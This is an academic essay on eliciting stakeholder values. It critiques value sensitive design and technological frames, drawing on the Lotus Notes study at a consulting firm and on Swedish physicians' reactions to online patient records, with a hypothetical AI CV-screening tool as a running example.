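Friedman, Kahn and Borning based value sensitive design on the claim that certain values are universal, although cultures express them differently. Borning later criticized this claim. In *Next steps for value sensitive design*, Borning and Muller (2012) proposed that the approach take a pluralistic position on values and put any list of values in context. They also wanted publications to give more room to participants' voices and to make clear who the researchers were.

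Assuming universal values is a problem partly because somebody must have the authority to decide which values are universal. The assumption can also distort the evidence. An analyst who is sure that everybody values privacy is likely to interpret the older person's remark about visitors as a concern for privacy, when the person might have said "dignity" if asked.

The categories in *The Watcher and the Watched* reflect the researchers' own judgment. Some people accepted the camera because anyone who disliked it could avoid the plaza. Friedman and colleagues called this "implied consent" and classified it under "nonissue", not "informed consent", because these people were explaining why they saw no problem. That choice is defensible, but it helps explain why informed consent accounts for none of the reasons for accepting the display, and another team might have classified the same answers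 differently. To their credit, the researchers explained the decision and released the *Coding Manual for “The Watcher and The Watched”* for others to use and modify.

Proponents of the approach have largely accepted the criticism. Friedman, Hendry and colleagues (2020) write in *The future of value sensitive design* that many of the proposals are now part of the approach's theory and practice. They consider it good practice to include a "Researcher Stance" section in which researchers disclose their background, relevant values and relation to the participants. Readers can use this information to look for possible biases, although disclosure does not remove them. In a project on post-conflict healing in Rwanda, for example, Yoo and colleagues stated that their team combined North American researchers with Rwandan counsellors and interpreters, and that it was independent of the Rwandan government.

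Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021), in *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*, treat whether values are universal as an open question and point out that Borning and Muller saw problems with purely local values too. If a value matters only to one group, it is unclear whether findings about it apply to anyone else. An analyst can make considerable progress without taking sides by recording what people say in their own words and testing elsewhere whether the same concerns arise. Friedman and others, for example, repeated the camera interviews in Sweden. Agreement between two rich countries would be weak evidence of universality, though disagreement would be a good reason to doubt it.

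The 2021 article also concedes that value sensitive design had not dealt directly with power, including the researchers' own. Researchers decide which stakeholders to hear, in what order, and what counts as a finding. A section stating their stance does not add the views of a group they never approached.

### Starting from a list

Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche raised a related objection in 2009. Friedman and Kahn had published a list of twelve values that technology often affects: privacy, autonomy, trust, accountability, informed consent, freedom from bias, welfare, property, identity, calmness, universal usability and environmental sustainability. Le Dantec and colleagues argued that the list favors these values over others. A researcher who starts with it may find the twelve and overlook whatever else people care about.

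Friedman and colleagues reply that the list was never meant to be canonical and only gives examples of commonly held values. This reply addresses only what they intended, and a list can narrow a search regardless. The 2017 survey of methods gives a better answer because it concedes the risk. A list helps newcomers get started and can persuade sceptical engineers that values are a proper subject for them, but it is always incomplete and people can misuse it to favour the values on it. Burmeister and colleagues, for instance, proposed adding freedom after a study of older people in Australia. Fieldwork can thus correct the list, although adding a thirteenth value to the original twelve doesn't remove the weakness.

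The applicant's wish for somebody to hear his explanation does not clearly fit any of the twelve values. An analyst working from the list would probably record it as freedom from bias, test the tool for bias and, if it passed, report that the problem was solved, even though nobody had heard the applicant's explanation. It is safer to collect people's reasons first, then use the list to check whether the interviews missed anything. Critics have also complained that the approach lacks an ethical theory, but a theory would help more with judging between values than with finding them.

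### Elicitation for AI systems

Recent work on AI makes the objection about lists newly relevant. *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) studies toolkits, such as card decks and interactive websites, that prompt developers to think about fairness, transparency and similar values. It cites a review of 27 such toolkits by Wong and colleagues, who found that they recommend involving stakeholders but give little guidance on whom to involve or how.

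Sadek and colleagues narrowed 63 toolkits down to two, one from Nokia and one from MIT. They held four online workshops with 17 early-career AI researchers, nearly all students. Participants read the Nokia cards and a list of values from value sensitive design, then assigned values to each card, first alone and then as a group until they agreed. Later they brainstormed with both toolkits. The researchers found that the values of value sensitive design closely matched those of responsible AI, and that worked examples and open-ended prompts helped participants understand values and think about building them into systems.

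The close match is not very surprising, because participants chose values from a ready-made list, had little opportunity to suggest others, and had to settle their disagreements before the exercise ended. The workshops are better evidence of how developers learn to talk about values than of which values AI affects, since nobody took part as someone an AI system had assessed.

In a statement of their positions, the researchers give their regions of origin and fields and say that they work in academia and industry. The statement would have been more helpful if it had also mentioned that two of the four worked at Nokia Bell Labs, since one of the toolkits was Nokia's. Readers can find this in the list of affiliations, though, and the researchers removed mentions of that toolkit's creator from the copy that participants used.

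Surati and colleagues and He and colleagues studied interviews with recruiters and forum posts by job seekers, which come closer to the people concerned. The job seekers wrote their posts without a researcher's leading questions, but nobody could follow up by asking them why. An analyst of the CV tool could read such posts before writing the interview questions, then ask about any recurring complaint that neither the vendor nor the recruiter has mentioned.

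## Analysing how people interpret a technology

When an interviewer asks a recruiter whether it is acceptable for the CV tool to rank applicants, her answer depends on what she thinks the tool does as well as on what she cares about. Two recruiters who both want a person to consider every applicant might disagree simply because one thinks the tool rejects people and the other thinks it puts them in order. An analyst who recorded only their judgements would wrongly conclude that they had different values. The analyst also has to find out how each recruiter understands the tool, and can use technological frames to organise what they say about it.

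### What a frame contains

The recruiter's frame might include the assumption that a high score means relevant experience, the expectation that the tool will save her a day on every vacancy, and knowledge of how to sort the list but not of how the tool computes the scores. Orlikowski and Gash also include in a frame people's understanding of what happens when a technology is used in a particular setting, so recruiters at two firms could have different frames for the same software.

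People rarely reflect on their frames, so researchers also have to look for them in metaphors, stories, pictures and behaviour. When a researcher asked one consultant how useful a new program was, the consultant fetched a cartoon expressing scepticism about workplace technology.

Frames help people act in unclear situations, but they can also lead people to interpret new facts to fit old beliefs. Orlikowski and Gash cite Facit, a maker of mechanical calculators. Its executives were so sure their machines were superior that they did not recognise the threat from electronic calculators until the company was close to failure.

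Individuals hold frames, so it is not obvious when a group has one. Orlikowski and Gash borrow Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, in which family members look alike even if no single feature is common to them all. People share a frame if some of their core assumptions, expectations and knowledge are similar, usually because they trained or work closely together. This standard is loose because it does not specify how many recruiters have to agree, or about what. If nine of twelve recruiters call the tool a sorting aid, an analyst can reasonably call this the recruiters' frame but should still report what the other three said.

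### Differences between groups and within one

Two groups have congruent frames if they think about the same aspects of a technology and take similar, though not necessarily identical, views of them. Their frames are incongruent if they differ in important ways on the same aspect. For example, technologists may regard a database as easy to reshape, while users who have only seen one fixed screen regard it as rigid. One of the authors saw a project fail because of such a difference. Staff came to design sessions expecting small changes to their existing system, but the consultants running the sessions thought their job was to build a new system around a redesigned work process. Communication broke down, and the organisation eventually suspended the project.

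Inconsistency occurs within a single group, when parts of its frame conflict. Orlikowski and Gash describe people who believe a new conferencing system will help their group collaborate, but who each expect somebody else to type in the comments. These people praise the system in public and carry on working as before. An analyst who only compared this group with others could easily miss the problem, because its members agree with each other.

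In *Inconsistent and Incongruent Frames During IT-enabled Change*, Young, Mathiassen and Davidson (2016) studied a change to a company's sales process and concluded that inconsistency and incongruence are equally important, have distinct roles and affect each other. In the CV case, the managers who bought the tool might say that recruiters make every decision and also that the company now needs only half as many recruiters. Recruiters who noticed the second statement might stop believing the first. The inconsistency among the managers would then contribute to an incongruence between managers and recruiters.

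### Lotus Notes at Alpha

Orlikowski and Gash illustrated these ideas with a study of a consulting firm they call Alpha, which had more than 10,000 employees and offices in hundreds of cities. Consultants in different offices often worked on similar problems without sharing what they had learned. To change this, the firm bought Lotus Notes, a program that combined email, computer conferences and shared databases, for all its consultants and support staff.

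One of the two authors followed the arrival of Notes in a single large office from February to June 1991, and spent about five weeks of that time, before the technologists installed it, learning how people worked. The researcher conducted 91 interviews of about an hour each, 59 with consultants and support staff and 32 with the technologists who installed and maintained the system. The researcher also read manuals, watched the training video, attended meetings and classes, and used a dial-up connection to see how people were using the databases. This last source was valuable because it did not depend on what people said about Notes.

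The researchers first separated the material by group. Within each group, they picked out statements and actions that reflected assumptions, knowledge or expectations about Notes, and sorted them into categories drawn from the material. They then compared the groups' categories to find common themes, recoded all the material using those themes, and adjusted the themes until they covered as much of it as possible. Finally, they compared the results across jobs and ranks. Because they analysed each group separately first, the technologists' way of dividing up the subject did not determine how they read the consultants' answers.

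Orlikowski and Gash had tried a different approach two years earlier, when they drew seven broad categories from the research literature. Only two of these, issues around use and criteria of success, appeared in the Alpha data. Relations with vendors, regulators and other outside parties, for instance, did not appear. They conclude that it is better to discover frames in the setting being studied than to assume them in advance, which is also the lesson of the dispute over value sensitive design's list of twelve values. But the evidence is only suggestive, because the interviews were unstructured and a subject that nobody raised could still have been part of somebody's frame. Orlikowski and Gash also do not report that a second person coded the interviews independently, so it is hard to know whether another team would have found the same themes.

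Orlikowski and Gash had expected managers and consultants to have different frames but found no substantial difference. The chairman approved the purchase of Notes, but no other manager outside the technology department took part in the decision, so managers came to it as ordinary users. Consultants also hoped to become managers and were learning to think like them. Orlikowski and Gash therefore grouped everyone outside the technology department together as users. This makes sense for the consultants but less sense for the secretaries and other support staff, who accounted for eight of the interviews and were not on the consultants' career ladder.

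### What technologists and users made of Notes

The themes fell into three domains. *Nature of technology* covers what people think a technology is and can do. *Technology strategy* covers why they think the organisation introduced it and what they would count as success. *Technology in use* covers how they think people use it, or will use it, day to day, and with what consequences. The table gives a remark from each side on each domain.

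| Part of the frame | A technologist | A user |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of technology | "I knew in an hour that it was a breakthrough product" | "It's big email" |
| Technology strategy | "We want to transform the way we deliver service to clients" | "Notes will do to fax what fax did to telex, replace it" |
| Technology in use | "People are smart, they'll figure out what to do" | "I don't know what it can do for me" |

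The chief information officer, who made the remark about a breakthrough, had bought a plain electronic mail system a few weeks before he saw Notes. He reversed his decision after playing with a demonstration copy for two days. He and his staff tended to praise what Notes could do without saying how consultants would use it. The users had heard very little. A few weeks before the installation, about a year after the purchase, some knew nothing about Notes, and one had learned of it from the *Wall Street Journal*. Others compared it with familiar things such as spreadsheets, word processors and video games, or imagined "the great file in the sky". Most of these comparisons were with tools for one person, whereas the technologists understood Notes as a tool for groups.

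On strategy, the technologists expected Notes to change the firm's culture. Users expected faster communication at best, and several doubted that Notes would help at all. One principal, a member of the firm's highest rank, thought that business depended on relationships and that ideas came up over lunch. Another, whose team sat within 20 feet, put Notes last among five ways of reaching them.

The differences over use had practical results. The chief information officer believed the value of Notes grew with the number of users, so he wanted to install it everywhere as fast as possible. His staff cut back on training, partly because time and money were limited and partly because they thought that Notes was easy to learn and that consultants disliked classes. Users found the training too basic and wanted someone to show them applications that would help with their own work. One manager had worked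 600 hours of overtime that year and was too tired to think about Notes.

By the end of the study, consultants were using Notes mainly for email and sometimes to transfer files. Most were not sharing expertise through the databases, which the firm had hoped they would do. The technologists were using the databases this way, in lively discussions of computer viruses and hardware.

The technologists' frame was also inconsistent. They talked about transforming the business, but when the researcher asked how they would judge success, they cited the numbers of users, servers and databases. One manager thought they had done very well because they had installed 7,000 copies in two years. None of these figures could show whether clients were getting better service. Orlikowski and Gash suggest that the technologists used technical measures because the firm judged them on how well the technology ran.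 The users were more consistent. They wanted Notes to improve their work and said they would judge it by fees, new clients or a lighter workload.

The technologists' view of users was also inconsistent. They gave users little training because they thought users were clever enough to explore Notes for themselves, but did not teach them to build applications because they feared the damage users might do. One technologist labelled a database of people waiting for the software "rollout victims".

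### Frames or incentives

Orlikowski and Gash argue that the incongruence made Notes harder to introduce and helps explain why the office did not get the benefits the firm had expected. Their account is plausible, particularly for people who had no idea what Notes was, since someone who thinks a program is a new spreadsheet is unlikely to start a discussion on it.

But the consultants also had reasons not to share that had little to do with misunderstanding. Under Alpha's "up or out" career system, consultants who were not promoted had to leave. According to one user, success at the lower levels meant chargeable hours and important clients. A consultant who understood Notes perfectly might still have preferred to keep her good ideas to herself and spend her time on billable work. The technologists, who shared information freely, received regular salaries and did not face this system. Because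 they differed from the consultants in both incentives and frames, a study of one office cannot separate the effects of the two.

Orlikowski and Gash accept that frames are only part of the explanation. They recommend studying frames alongside power, rewards and working practices, and refer to a longer analysis of Alpha that covers career paths and rewards. They also suggest distinguishing incongruence caused by a lack of information from incongruence caused by politics. Better training might have helped the consultant who thought Notes was a spreadsheet, but it would have done little for one who was protecting their chances of promotion.

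The same caution applies to the CV tool. Recruiters may ignore the scores because they misunderstand them, or because they suspect that the company will need fewer recruiters once everybody relies on the scores. An analyst would have to ask recruiters about their jobs as well as the software.

### What the consultants cared about

The interviews contain a good deal of evidence about values, mostly in what people said about technology in use, although the researchers did not set out to identify values. Users worried about who would see confidential material about clients and about colleagues' pay and performance reviews. They wanted to control how others used their work. One was afraid that someone in Wichita would rely on an opinion written in New York without knowing its limits. Another wondered whether a court could demand the databases in a malpractice case.

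The chief information officer also cared about confidentiality, and called it a cultural value of the firm. He thought Notes raised no new issues and the existing norms would carry over to it. He and the worried consultants apparently shared a value but disagreed about whether Notes threatened it. An analyst would have been wrong to infer from his relaxed attitude that he did not care about clients' privacy.

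Conversely, people can share a frame and still differ in what they want to protect. Orlikowski and Gash treat the users as having a single frame, but they report that people of different ranks worried about different things. Principals were especially concerned about security and confidentiality, and one user did not want managers to see all the financial information about clients, because managers leave and may join competitors. Managers and senior consultants worried more about being wrong in public and being liable for mistakes. The ranks agreed that putting information into Notes was risky, but each worried mainly about its own risks.

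Nobody interviewed the clients, who were indirect stakeholders because consultants might put information about them into Notes. The evidence of what clients cared about therefore comes only from consultants, who had their own reasons for keeping clients' information from colleagues and competitors. A client might have cared less about confidentiality than the consultants supposed, or might have been glad to benefit from what Alpha had learned elsewhere. The study also records people's fears about access without examining what controls Notes offered, so it cannot show which fears were justified.

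These omissions are reasonable in a study of why an organisation struggled with new software, but they become serious if an analyst uses the same design to study an AI system that assesses people outside the organisation. Interviews with the insurer's managers, recruiters and technologists could produce a detailed comparison of frames but leave out the applicant entirely.

### Whether the three parts fit other technologies

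Orlikowski and Gash concede that the three parts overlap. If a recruiter calls the CV tool "a cheap way of turning people down", she is describing what it is, why the company bought it and how people use it. An analyst can file the remark under all three parts, but should be wary of conclusions based on how often each part comes up. Orlikowski and Gash derived the parts from one program at one firm, although they thought the parts would probably apply more widely.

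A decade later, few researchers had tested this. In 2004, Davidson and Pai's *Making Sense of Technological Frames* found 52 works that cited the original article, but only five had analysed anybody's frames. Further searches brought the total to eight. The settings included an insurance market, a bank, a lift company and a digital library. Each study used its own names for the parts of a frame, and some used a different number of parts, but several parts resembled the original three. For instance, "nature of technological change" in Barrett's study of electronic trading in London's insurance market overlapped with technology strategy. Barrett also found something new, the importance people attached to the market's institutions.

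Later studies differ on how many parts a technological frame has. *Decoding technological frames* (2024) identifies eight, based on interviews with professionals from various industries about business analytics, the use of data to guide business decisions. The number depends partly on how finely researchers divide the material, so the five extra parts do not show that the original three were wrong. It is more worrying if researchers stop looking for new parts. In *A Cognitive Method for Comparing and Elaborating on Technology Frames*, Ghobadi and Mathiassen (2023) complain that many studies now rely on the three ready-made parts and so miss wider ideas and the connections between them. This is ironic, because Orlikowski and Gash proposed the three parts after finding that their own ready-made categories mostly did not fit. However, they invited this use by suggesting that researchers begin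 coding with the three parts and check whether they need new ones.

Dividing people into groups in advance can hide as much as dividing the subject. Olesen, Narayan and Ramachandra (2013), in *Technological frames: influence of group frames*, followed a New Zealand university with about 350 staff for ten years, conducting 30 staff interviews each year. They started with senior managers, staff and computer system developers as their groups. Among the staff, they found a smaller group who understood the technology differently from their colleagues and had the attention of senior managers. The researchers could not have traced this group's influence if they had left it in the general staff category. They also found that many earlier studies gave little or no justification for their choice of groups.

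Gal and Berente (2008), in *A social representations perspective on information systems implementation*, object to the framework more generally. They argue that it focuses too much on the technology, on a limited period and on individuals, so researchers end up explaining symptoms. They prefer the theory of social representations, which studies how groups form and change a shared understanding of something. The CV case partly supports their criticism. If the applicant distrusts the tool because employers have ignored his letters for years, questions about the tool alone will not reveal this. An analyst can partly compensate by asking what the tool reminds him of and what applying for jobs was like before.

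Incongruence may also be too weak a term for some differences. Davidson and Pai describe a study by Khoo of a digital library for earth science education, in which some people saw a library that happened to be digital, while others saw a digital object that served as a library. Khoo called such frames incommensurate, because people cannot understand the concepts of one in terms of the other. This is a strong claim about colleagues who were trying to write a policy together. At least in milder cases, it would be sensible to ask each side to explain the other's view before concluding that they cannot.

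### How frames change, and who changes them

Six of the eight studies that Davidson and Pai reviewed described frames at a single point in time. Researchers can ask people what they used to think, but people tend to reconstruct their earlier views in light of their present ones. One technologist interviewed at Alpha may have done this. He recalled hating Notes at first and said he had since seen its value to the firm. By then he had helped install it across the country for a boss who considered it a revolution, so he had good reasons to remember his doubts as a failure to appreciate the software.

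Elizabeth Davidson avoided some of this difficulty in a study of an insurance company's sales system by combining interviews and project documents with long periods of observation. Over time, people's attention shifted between parts of their frames much more than their beliefs about each part changed. During design and installation, neither developers nor users thought much about how the system would affect daily work. Once the system was in use, users thought about this a great deal, and a disagreement with the developers became apparent. An analyst who had interviewed everybody only during the design stage might have reported that the groups agreed.

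This is compatible with Orlikowski and Gash's view that early interpretations tend to harden, since people can keep a belief while giving it more or less attention. But it affects when to hold interviews. A recruiter who has just seen a demonstration of the CV tool will probably talk about its features. Six months later, after a friend has applied for a job and heard nothing, she may talk about rejection letters. An analyst would learn most by interviewing her both times.

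Some people are also better placed than others to change how a technology is seen. In *The social and political construction of technological frames*, Lin and Silva (2005) found that the technical team at a European bank had influenced the frames of users and senior managers to make sure that a new system was introduced smoothly. Orlikowski and Gash describe with approval a similar case, in which a school principal realised that teachers felt threatened by the arrival of microcomputers, presented the computers as an aid to the existing curriculum, and introduced them successfully.

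People who want to install a system have good reason to bring other groups' frames into line with their own, but this makes values harder to identify. If the analyst arrives after a successful campaign, the frames may be congruent because one group has persuaded the others to stop raising an objection. The teachers might still have a sound concern about losing control of their lessons. It helps to ask when people came to their present view and who explained the technology to them, and to look for records of what they said before. For example, if the vendor trained the insurer's recruiters and they all call the tool "decision support", the phrase may have come from the vendor.

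Agreement is therefore not always a good sign, and incongruence can be harmless. Davidson and Pai point out that researchers had seldom questioned the assumption that incongruence is harmful, although some evidence suggested that differences in how people think can do no harm or even be useful. In one of the eight studies, Shaw and colleagues proposed that incongruence made users dissatisfied with computer support, but their analysis did not confirm this. Ghobadi and Mathiassen cite later work in which differences encouraged creative exploration and cooperation between departments. At the insurer, a recruiter's refusal to accept her manager's view that the tool makes the decisions may be the only reason anybody reads the CVs.

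### Measuring frames

Long interviews are slow to analyse, and studies that each use their own categories are difficult to compare. Several researchers have therefore tried to measure frames. Sahay and colleagues, whose 1994 work Davidson and Pai describe, used interviews about a geographical information system to list problems with introducing it. They then had the groups rate the problems, and analysed the ratings with multidimensional scaling, a statistical technique that represents similarities and differences as distances on a map. They could then measure how far apart the groups were on each problem. They did not connect the distances to any outcome, such as satisfaction with the system, so it remained unclear how large a distance had to be before it mattered.

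Davidson and Pai also recommend the repertory grid, a technique in which people compare several things and say how they differ. An analyst might ask the recruiter to compare the CV tool, a spreadsheet and a recruitment agency, and to say how any two of them are alike but differ from the third. If she said that the agency and the tool "both have opinions", the analyst would learn something about her frame that a direct question might not reveal. The users at Alpha made such comparisons unprompted when they likened Notes to fax machines and spreadsheets.

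Ghobadi and Mathiassen propose causal maps. The researcher searches the interviews for words such as "because", "so" and "if", separates each cause from its effect, and groups them under broader labels. The researcher then draws a diagram of circles and arrows for each group of people, and compares what the diagrams include and which ideas are most central. The recruiter might say that 400 applications leave too little time, which leads to reliance on the score. The vendor might say that identical criteria reduce favouritism and so lead to fairness. The maps would preserve people's reasons, which a list of opinions might leave out, although the reasons people give in an interview may not be the ones that motivate them.

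They also give advice on how to avoid biasing interviewees' answers. In their research on software developers of different generations, a pilot study had suggested that younger and older developers held preconceptions about each other. The researchers therefore did not mention that they were comparing generations, and asked each person about their general experience of building software. Similarly, if an analyst told recruiters that the next interviews would be with rejected applicants, the recruiters might defend their profession instead of describing the tool.

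Questionnaires can reach far more people. *Technological Frames, Organizational Capabilities, and IT Use* draws on a survey of 292 firms about electronic markets for buying supplies. It measures three of managers' frames, based on benefits, threats and adjustment, and relates them to the firms' capabilities and to how much the firms used the markets. The results largely supported its model of these relationships. More recently, *Digitalization starts in the minds of decision makers*, in the Journal of Management Studies, presents a questionnaire for measuring the frames of individual decision makers as a foundation for more quantitative work.

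A survey of this size can show whether a view is common and whether people who hold it tend to behave in a certain way. The Alpha interviews could not establish either beyond one firm. But respondents can only answer the questions they are given. If the users at Alpha had rated Notes for benefits, threat and adjustment, a low score for benefits could have come from someone who understood Notes and distrusted it, or from someone who thought it was a spreadsheet. Davidson and Pai were only cautiously optimistic about quantitative methods, partly because they expected standard measures to push researchers towards standard categories. For a new system, it is safer to write the questionnaire after the interviews, using the interviewees' own words, and to include an option for people who do not know what the system is.

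## Inferring values from interpretations of online patient records

In November 2012, Uppsala County Council in Sweden began letting its 350,000 residents read their medical records online. Patients who used the service mostly liked it, but many physicians objected strongly. Grünloh used the physicians' objections to try out her combination of technological frames and value sensitive design.

### The portal and its critics

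The project was already 15 years old when the portal opened. In *When patient empowerment encounters professional autonomy*, Erlingsdóttir and Lindholm trace it to 1997, when the council's IT strategist and his team began developing a "health account" modelled on online banking. In 2003 the Swedish Data Inspection Board stopped a planned county-wide launch because the law allowed digital access only to people who needed the records for their work. A new law removed this obstacle in 2008.

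The developers argued that access would empower patients. The local medical association feared that patients would misunderstand the terminology and take a suspected diagnosis for a confirmed one. Its chairperson said "politicians and IT geeks" were running the project. Erlingsdóttir and Lindholm conclude that the other participants never really accepted the physicians as legitimate partners in the development. Everybody else spoke on behalf of patients, who hardly took part themselves.

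Two features of the portal caused much of the dispute. One was a 14-day wait to read any note or test result that the physician had not signed. Patients could read signed ones immediately. The council later dropped the delay and let patients choose whether to see unsigned notes. *Patients’ Experiences of Accessing Their Electronic Health Records* (Moll, Rexhepi and colleagues, 2018) attributes the change to a court decision that such notes were public documents.

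The other was the log list, which showed patients the name of every health professional who had opened their record. Staff at any public clinic in the county could open a patient's record, so patients might want to check whether a neighbour who worked at one had opened theirs.

Physicians wrote their notes in a separate system, so they used the portal only if they were reading their own records as patients, but it still affected them.

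*Experiences of Healthcare Professionals to the Introduction in Sweden*, by Ålander and Scandurra, analyses a web survey sent to the council's physicians in June 2013. Of the 385 who answered the question, 82% disagreed or strongly disagreed that online access was a good reform. Only 25% of the 1,602 physicians replied to the survey, and angry physicians may have been more likely to reply, so the share of all physicians who disagreed could well have been lower. Nurses were less hostile. In a later survey, 40% of nurses in Uppsala called access a good reform, compared with 25% of nurses elsewhere in Sweden. The nurses' union had welcomed the service, while the physicians' local union distrusted it.

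The 61 physicians who had used the portal for themselves or a relative viewed it more favorably than their colleagues did. Ålander and Scandurra believe using it probably improved their opinion. But physicians who already liked the idea may have been more likely to log in.

### What twelve physicians said

A survey can show that physicians disliked the reform, but not how they interpreted it. In *The Record is Our Work Tool!*, Grünloh (2016) worked with Åsa Cajander and Gunilla Myreteg to analyse interviews with 12 physicians. Three researchers conducted the interviews in summer 2013, using the same 27 questions. Five of the physicians worked in orthopaedics, three in oncology, two in emergency medicine and two in internal medicine. The researchers had trouble finding volunteers and interviewed everyone who agreed.

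They sorted the answers into four themes:

- *Work tool.* The physicians saw the record as a means of communicating with colleagues. Some thought that writing for patients would make it less precise, and some considered leaving out a suspected serious disease until they had confirmed it and told the patient.
- *Process.* They were used to gathering results, consulting colleagues and settling on a plan before talking to the patient. One oncologist had left an elevated test result unsigned in order to discuss it with a colleague, and then received an email from the patient asking for a signature so that she could see it.
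- *Workload.* They expected more phone calls and longer explanations. An orthopaedist gave the example of a patient who worries about a blood value of 23 because the normal limit is 20.
- *Control.* They suspected that patients would use the portal, and especially the log list, to check up on them.

Although some were hostile to online patient records, others were open to them. A specialist in internal medicine thought patients forgot 75% of what physicians told them and would benefit from reading it later. One oncologist had no objection as long as patients knew they might see a result at night, when they could not reach anyone.

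Grünloh and her colleagues matched the first theme to the nature of the technology, process and workload to technology in use, and control partly to technology in use and partly to strategy. They found too little material to analyze strategy properly, because nobody had told the physicians why politicians and managers wanted the portal. The physicians had to guess, and some guessed that it was meant for surveillance.

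This guess had some basis. Erlingsdóttir and Lindholm quote the IT strategist, who told a newspaper in 2003 that the council would benefit by gaining "an army of free controllers" to keep track of referrals and test results. There is no sign that the interviewed physicians remembered the article, but without it an analyst might have dismissed their suspicion as oversensitivity.

### From statements to values

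The 2016 study describes frames but does not name the values behind them. Grünloh later searched the frames for values on her own, using Friedman and Kahn's list as a guide. The table shows the main steps of her inference.

| What physicians said or expected | Part of the frame | Candidate value |
|---|---|---|
| "The record is our work tool; it has never been the patients'" | Nature of technology | Ownership |
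| Patients would see results first and press for answers | Technology in use | Physicians' professional autonomy |
| A physician should interpret results before the patient sees them | Technology in use | Professional authority, against patients' autonomy |
| "Is the patient supposed to act as the police?" | Technology in use and strategy | Trust, against patients' privacy |
| Patients would read bad news alone and become anxious | Technology in use | Patients' well-being |

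*Ownership* is the least convincing of these. Grünloh takes the remark about the work tool to mean that physicians saw the record as theirs, whereas many patients see it as their own. But people also call something their tool because they need it to work well. Other orthopaedists in the study complained that plain language would make the record less rigorous, which suggests that they cared about accuracy. Swedish patients had also long had the right to ask for paper copies, which the physicians did not find controversial. If they had objected to patients reading their property, they should have objected to the paper copies too.

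*Professional autonomy* has better support. Physicians had usually decided what to do by the time paper copies arrived, but the portal removed this head start. One oncologist planned to stop signing results that showed a disease had progressed, so that the patient could not read them before the oncologist called. This plan is better evidence than a complaint, but it doesn't settle which value was at stake, because withholding a signature both gives the physician control over the timing and spares the patient from reading bad news alone.

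*Patients' autonomy* was one of the council's aims, since people who know their results can take a larger part in decisions. Grünloh contrasts it with professional authority, the long tradition of physicians deciding alone. *Why Do They Need to Check Me?* (Grünloh et al., 2018), a second analysis of the same interviews, describes several of the physicians' remarks as paternalistic. The physicians said they favoured patient participation, but some described it as convincing the patient, or as offering a choice between treatments they already considered equally good. One compared patients to people who leave a car with a mechanic and are happy if he fixes it.

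An orthopaedist in the same analysis said, "I want to be respected for the education that I have." Friedman and Kahn's list of twelve values doesn't include respect, and Grünloh doesn't name it in the inference. An analyst who started from this physician's own words would probably have listed it first.

*Privacy and trust* conflict over the log list. The council introduced the list to protect patients' privacy, but many physicians took it as a sign that patients distrusted them. Grünloh distinguishes between trust in the technology, which the list was supposed to strengthen, and trust between patient and physician, which the physicians thought it endangered. Studying the software could reveal the first effect, but learning about the second required asking the physicians. Some of them had a more practical worry, that opening a record by mistake or while helping a colleague might look like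 snooping.

Physicians invoked *well-being* when they described a patient reading a first diagnosis of cancer at home. Orthopaedists as well as oncologists used this example. Grünloh and her colleagues suggest that physicians may have picked it up from each other or from newspapers, in which case its frequency would be weak evidence of how many had thought of it independently.

Grünloh infers no separate value from workload, one of the four themes, but mentions the pressure to catch up with patients when discussing autonomy. Yet physicians who say they are already short of staff may simply want to get home on time, and their well-being is as much a value as their patients' is.

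### A shared value and a disputed fact

The most useful result is that physicians and patients both wanted patients to be well but disagreed about what would make them so. The physicians opposed immediate access because they thought it would make patients anxious. Hanife Rexhepi and colleagues had interviewed cancer patients in Uppsala, who said that the long wait for a physician to contact them was worse than reading bad results online. Grünloh concludes that the tension is between frames, not values, so it would make sense to investigate whether the physicians' expectations are true.

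A little arithmetic makes the difference clearer. Suppose that a share *a* of patients feel better for reading their results early and a share *b* feel worse. Let *w* be the number of patients who would have to feel better to make up for one who feels worse. Someone who cares only about how patients feel will oppose early access if

*wb* > *a*

A physician and a patient who both set *w* at 1 can still disagree about early access. The physician expects 10% of patients to feel better and 40% to feel worse, and so opposes it. The patient expects 60% and 5%, and supports it. They have the same values, so a good survey could bring them to agree. A second physician might accept the patient's figures but set *w* at 20, giving one person's terror as much weight as the relief of twenty others. This physician would still oppose access, and no survey of patients' anxiety would change that.

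Other parts of the dispute were conflicts of values from the start. A physician who wants to finish an investigation undisturbed and a patient who wants to follow it as it happens each value their own autonomy. They could want different things from the portal even if they agreed on every fact about it.

### Weak points in the evidence

The researchers designed the interviews to study the physicians' work environment, not their values, so nobody systematically asked why a physician objected and then asked why again. Questions about the work environment also invite answers about workload and interruptions, so a physician who cared most about patients' privacy might have had little occasion to mention it.

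Grünloh alone inferred the values, and other readers might have inferred different ones. The two published analyses of the interviews differ even on what the physicians talked about. According to the 2016 study, no physician mentioned chronically ill patients, who often understand their own results well. The 2018 analysis describes physicians who expected these patients to benefit, and quotes one of them. Whether a remark expresses authority or concern is harder to judge, so researchers can certainly disagree about that too.

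The evidence about patients came from other studies, which had asked different questions. The cancer patients had used the portal, whereas the physicians mostly described what they expected to happen. Grünloh's case study also belonged to a research programme set up to accompany the portal's introduction, and the 2016 study recommends informing physicians about the benefits for patients. Researchers working for the medical association might have read the same transcripts and recommended informing patients about the risks.

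### Testing the inference

In the 2016 study, the researchers compared their coding of categories such as "Concerns" and "Work Environment", but not of values. A simple first test of the inference would be to have two people who had not seen Grünloh's conclusions each assign values to the same statements. They would probably agree fairly often that fear of a patient's anxiety expresses concern for well-being, and less often that "our work tool" expresses ownership.

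The physicians themselves are better placed to say whether the coders have understood them. The analyst could go back to them with the proposed values and some questions that separate one explanation from another:

- "Would you mind if patients could collect a paper copy on the day the result arrived?" A physician who is worried about timing should mind this as much as online access.
- "Suppose the clinic hired enough staff to answer every call. Would you still object?" If not, workload was probably the main problem. One oncologist came close to answering this unprompted, by saying that email with patients was a great idea but needed more people.
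- "What if patients could see routine results at once but had to wait for anything that might be cancer?" This should satisfy someone who mainly wants to protect patients from shock.
- "If it turned out that patients were no more anxious, would you change your mind?" A physician who says no has some other reason.

People may give the most flattering answer to such questions, since hardly anyone will tell an interviewer that they care more about their status than about a frightened patient. So the analyst should also look at what physicians do. If they delay signing only alarming results, concern for the patient is a plausible motive. If they delay signing all results, they more likely want control over their time or are behind with their paperwork.

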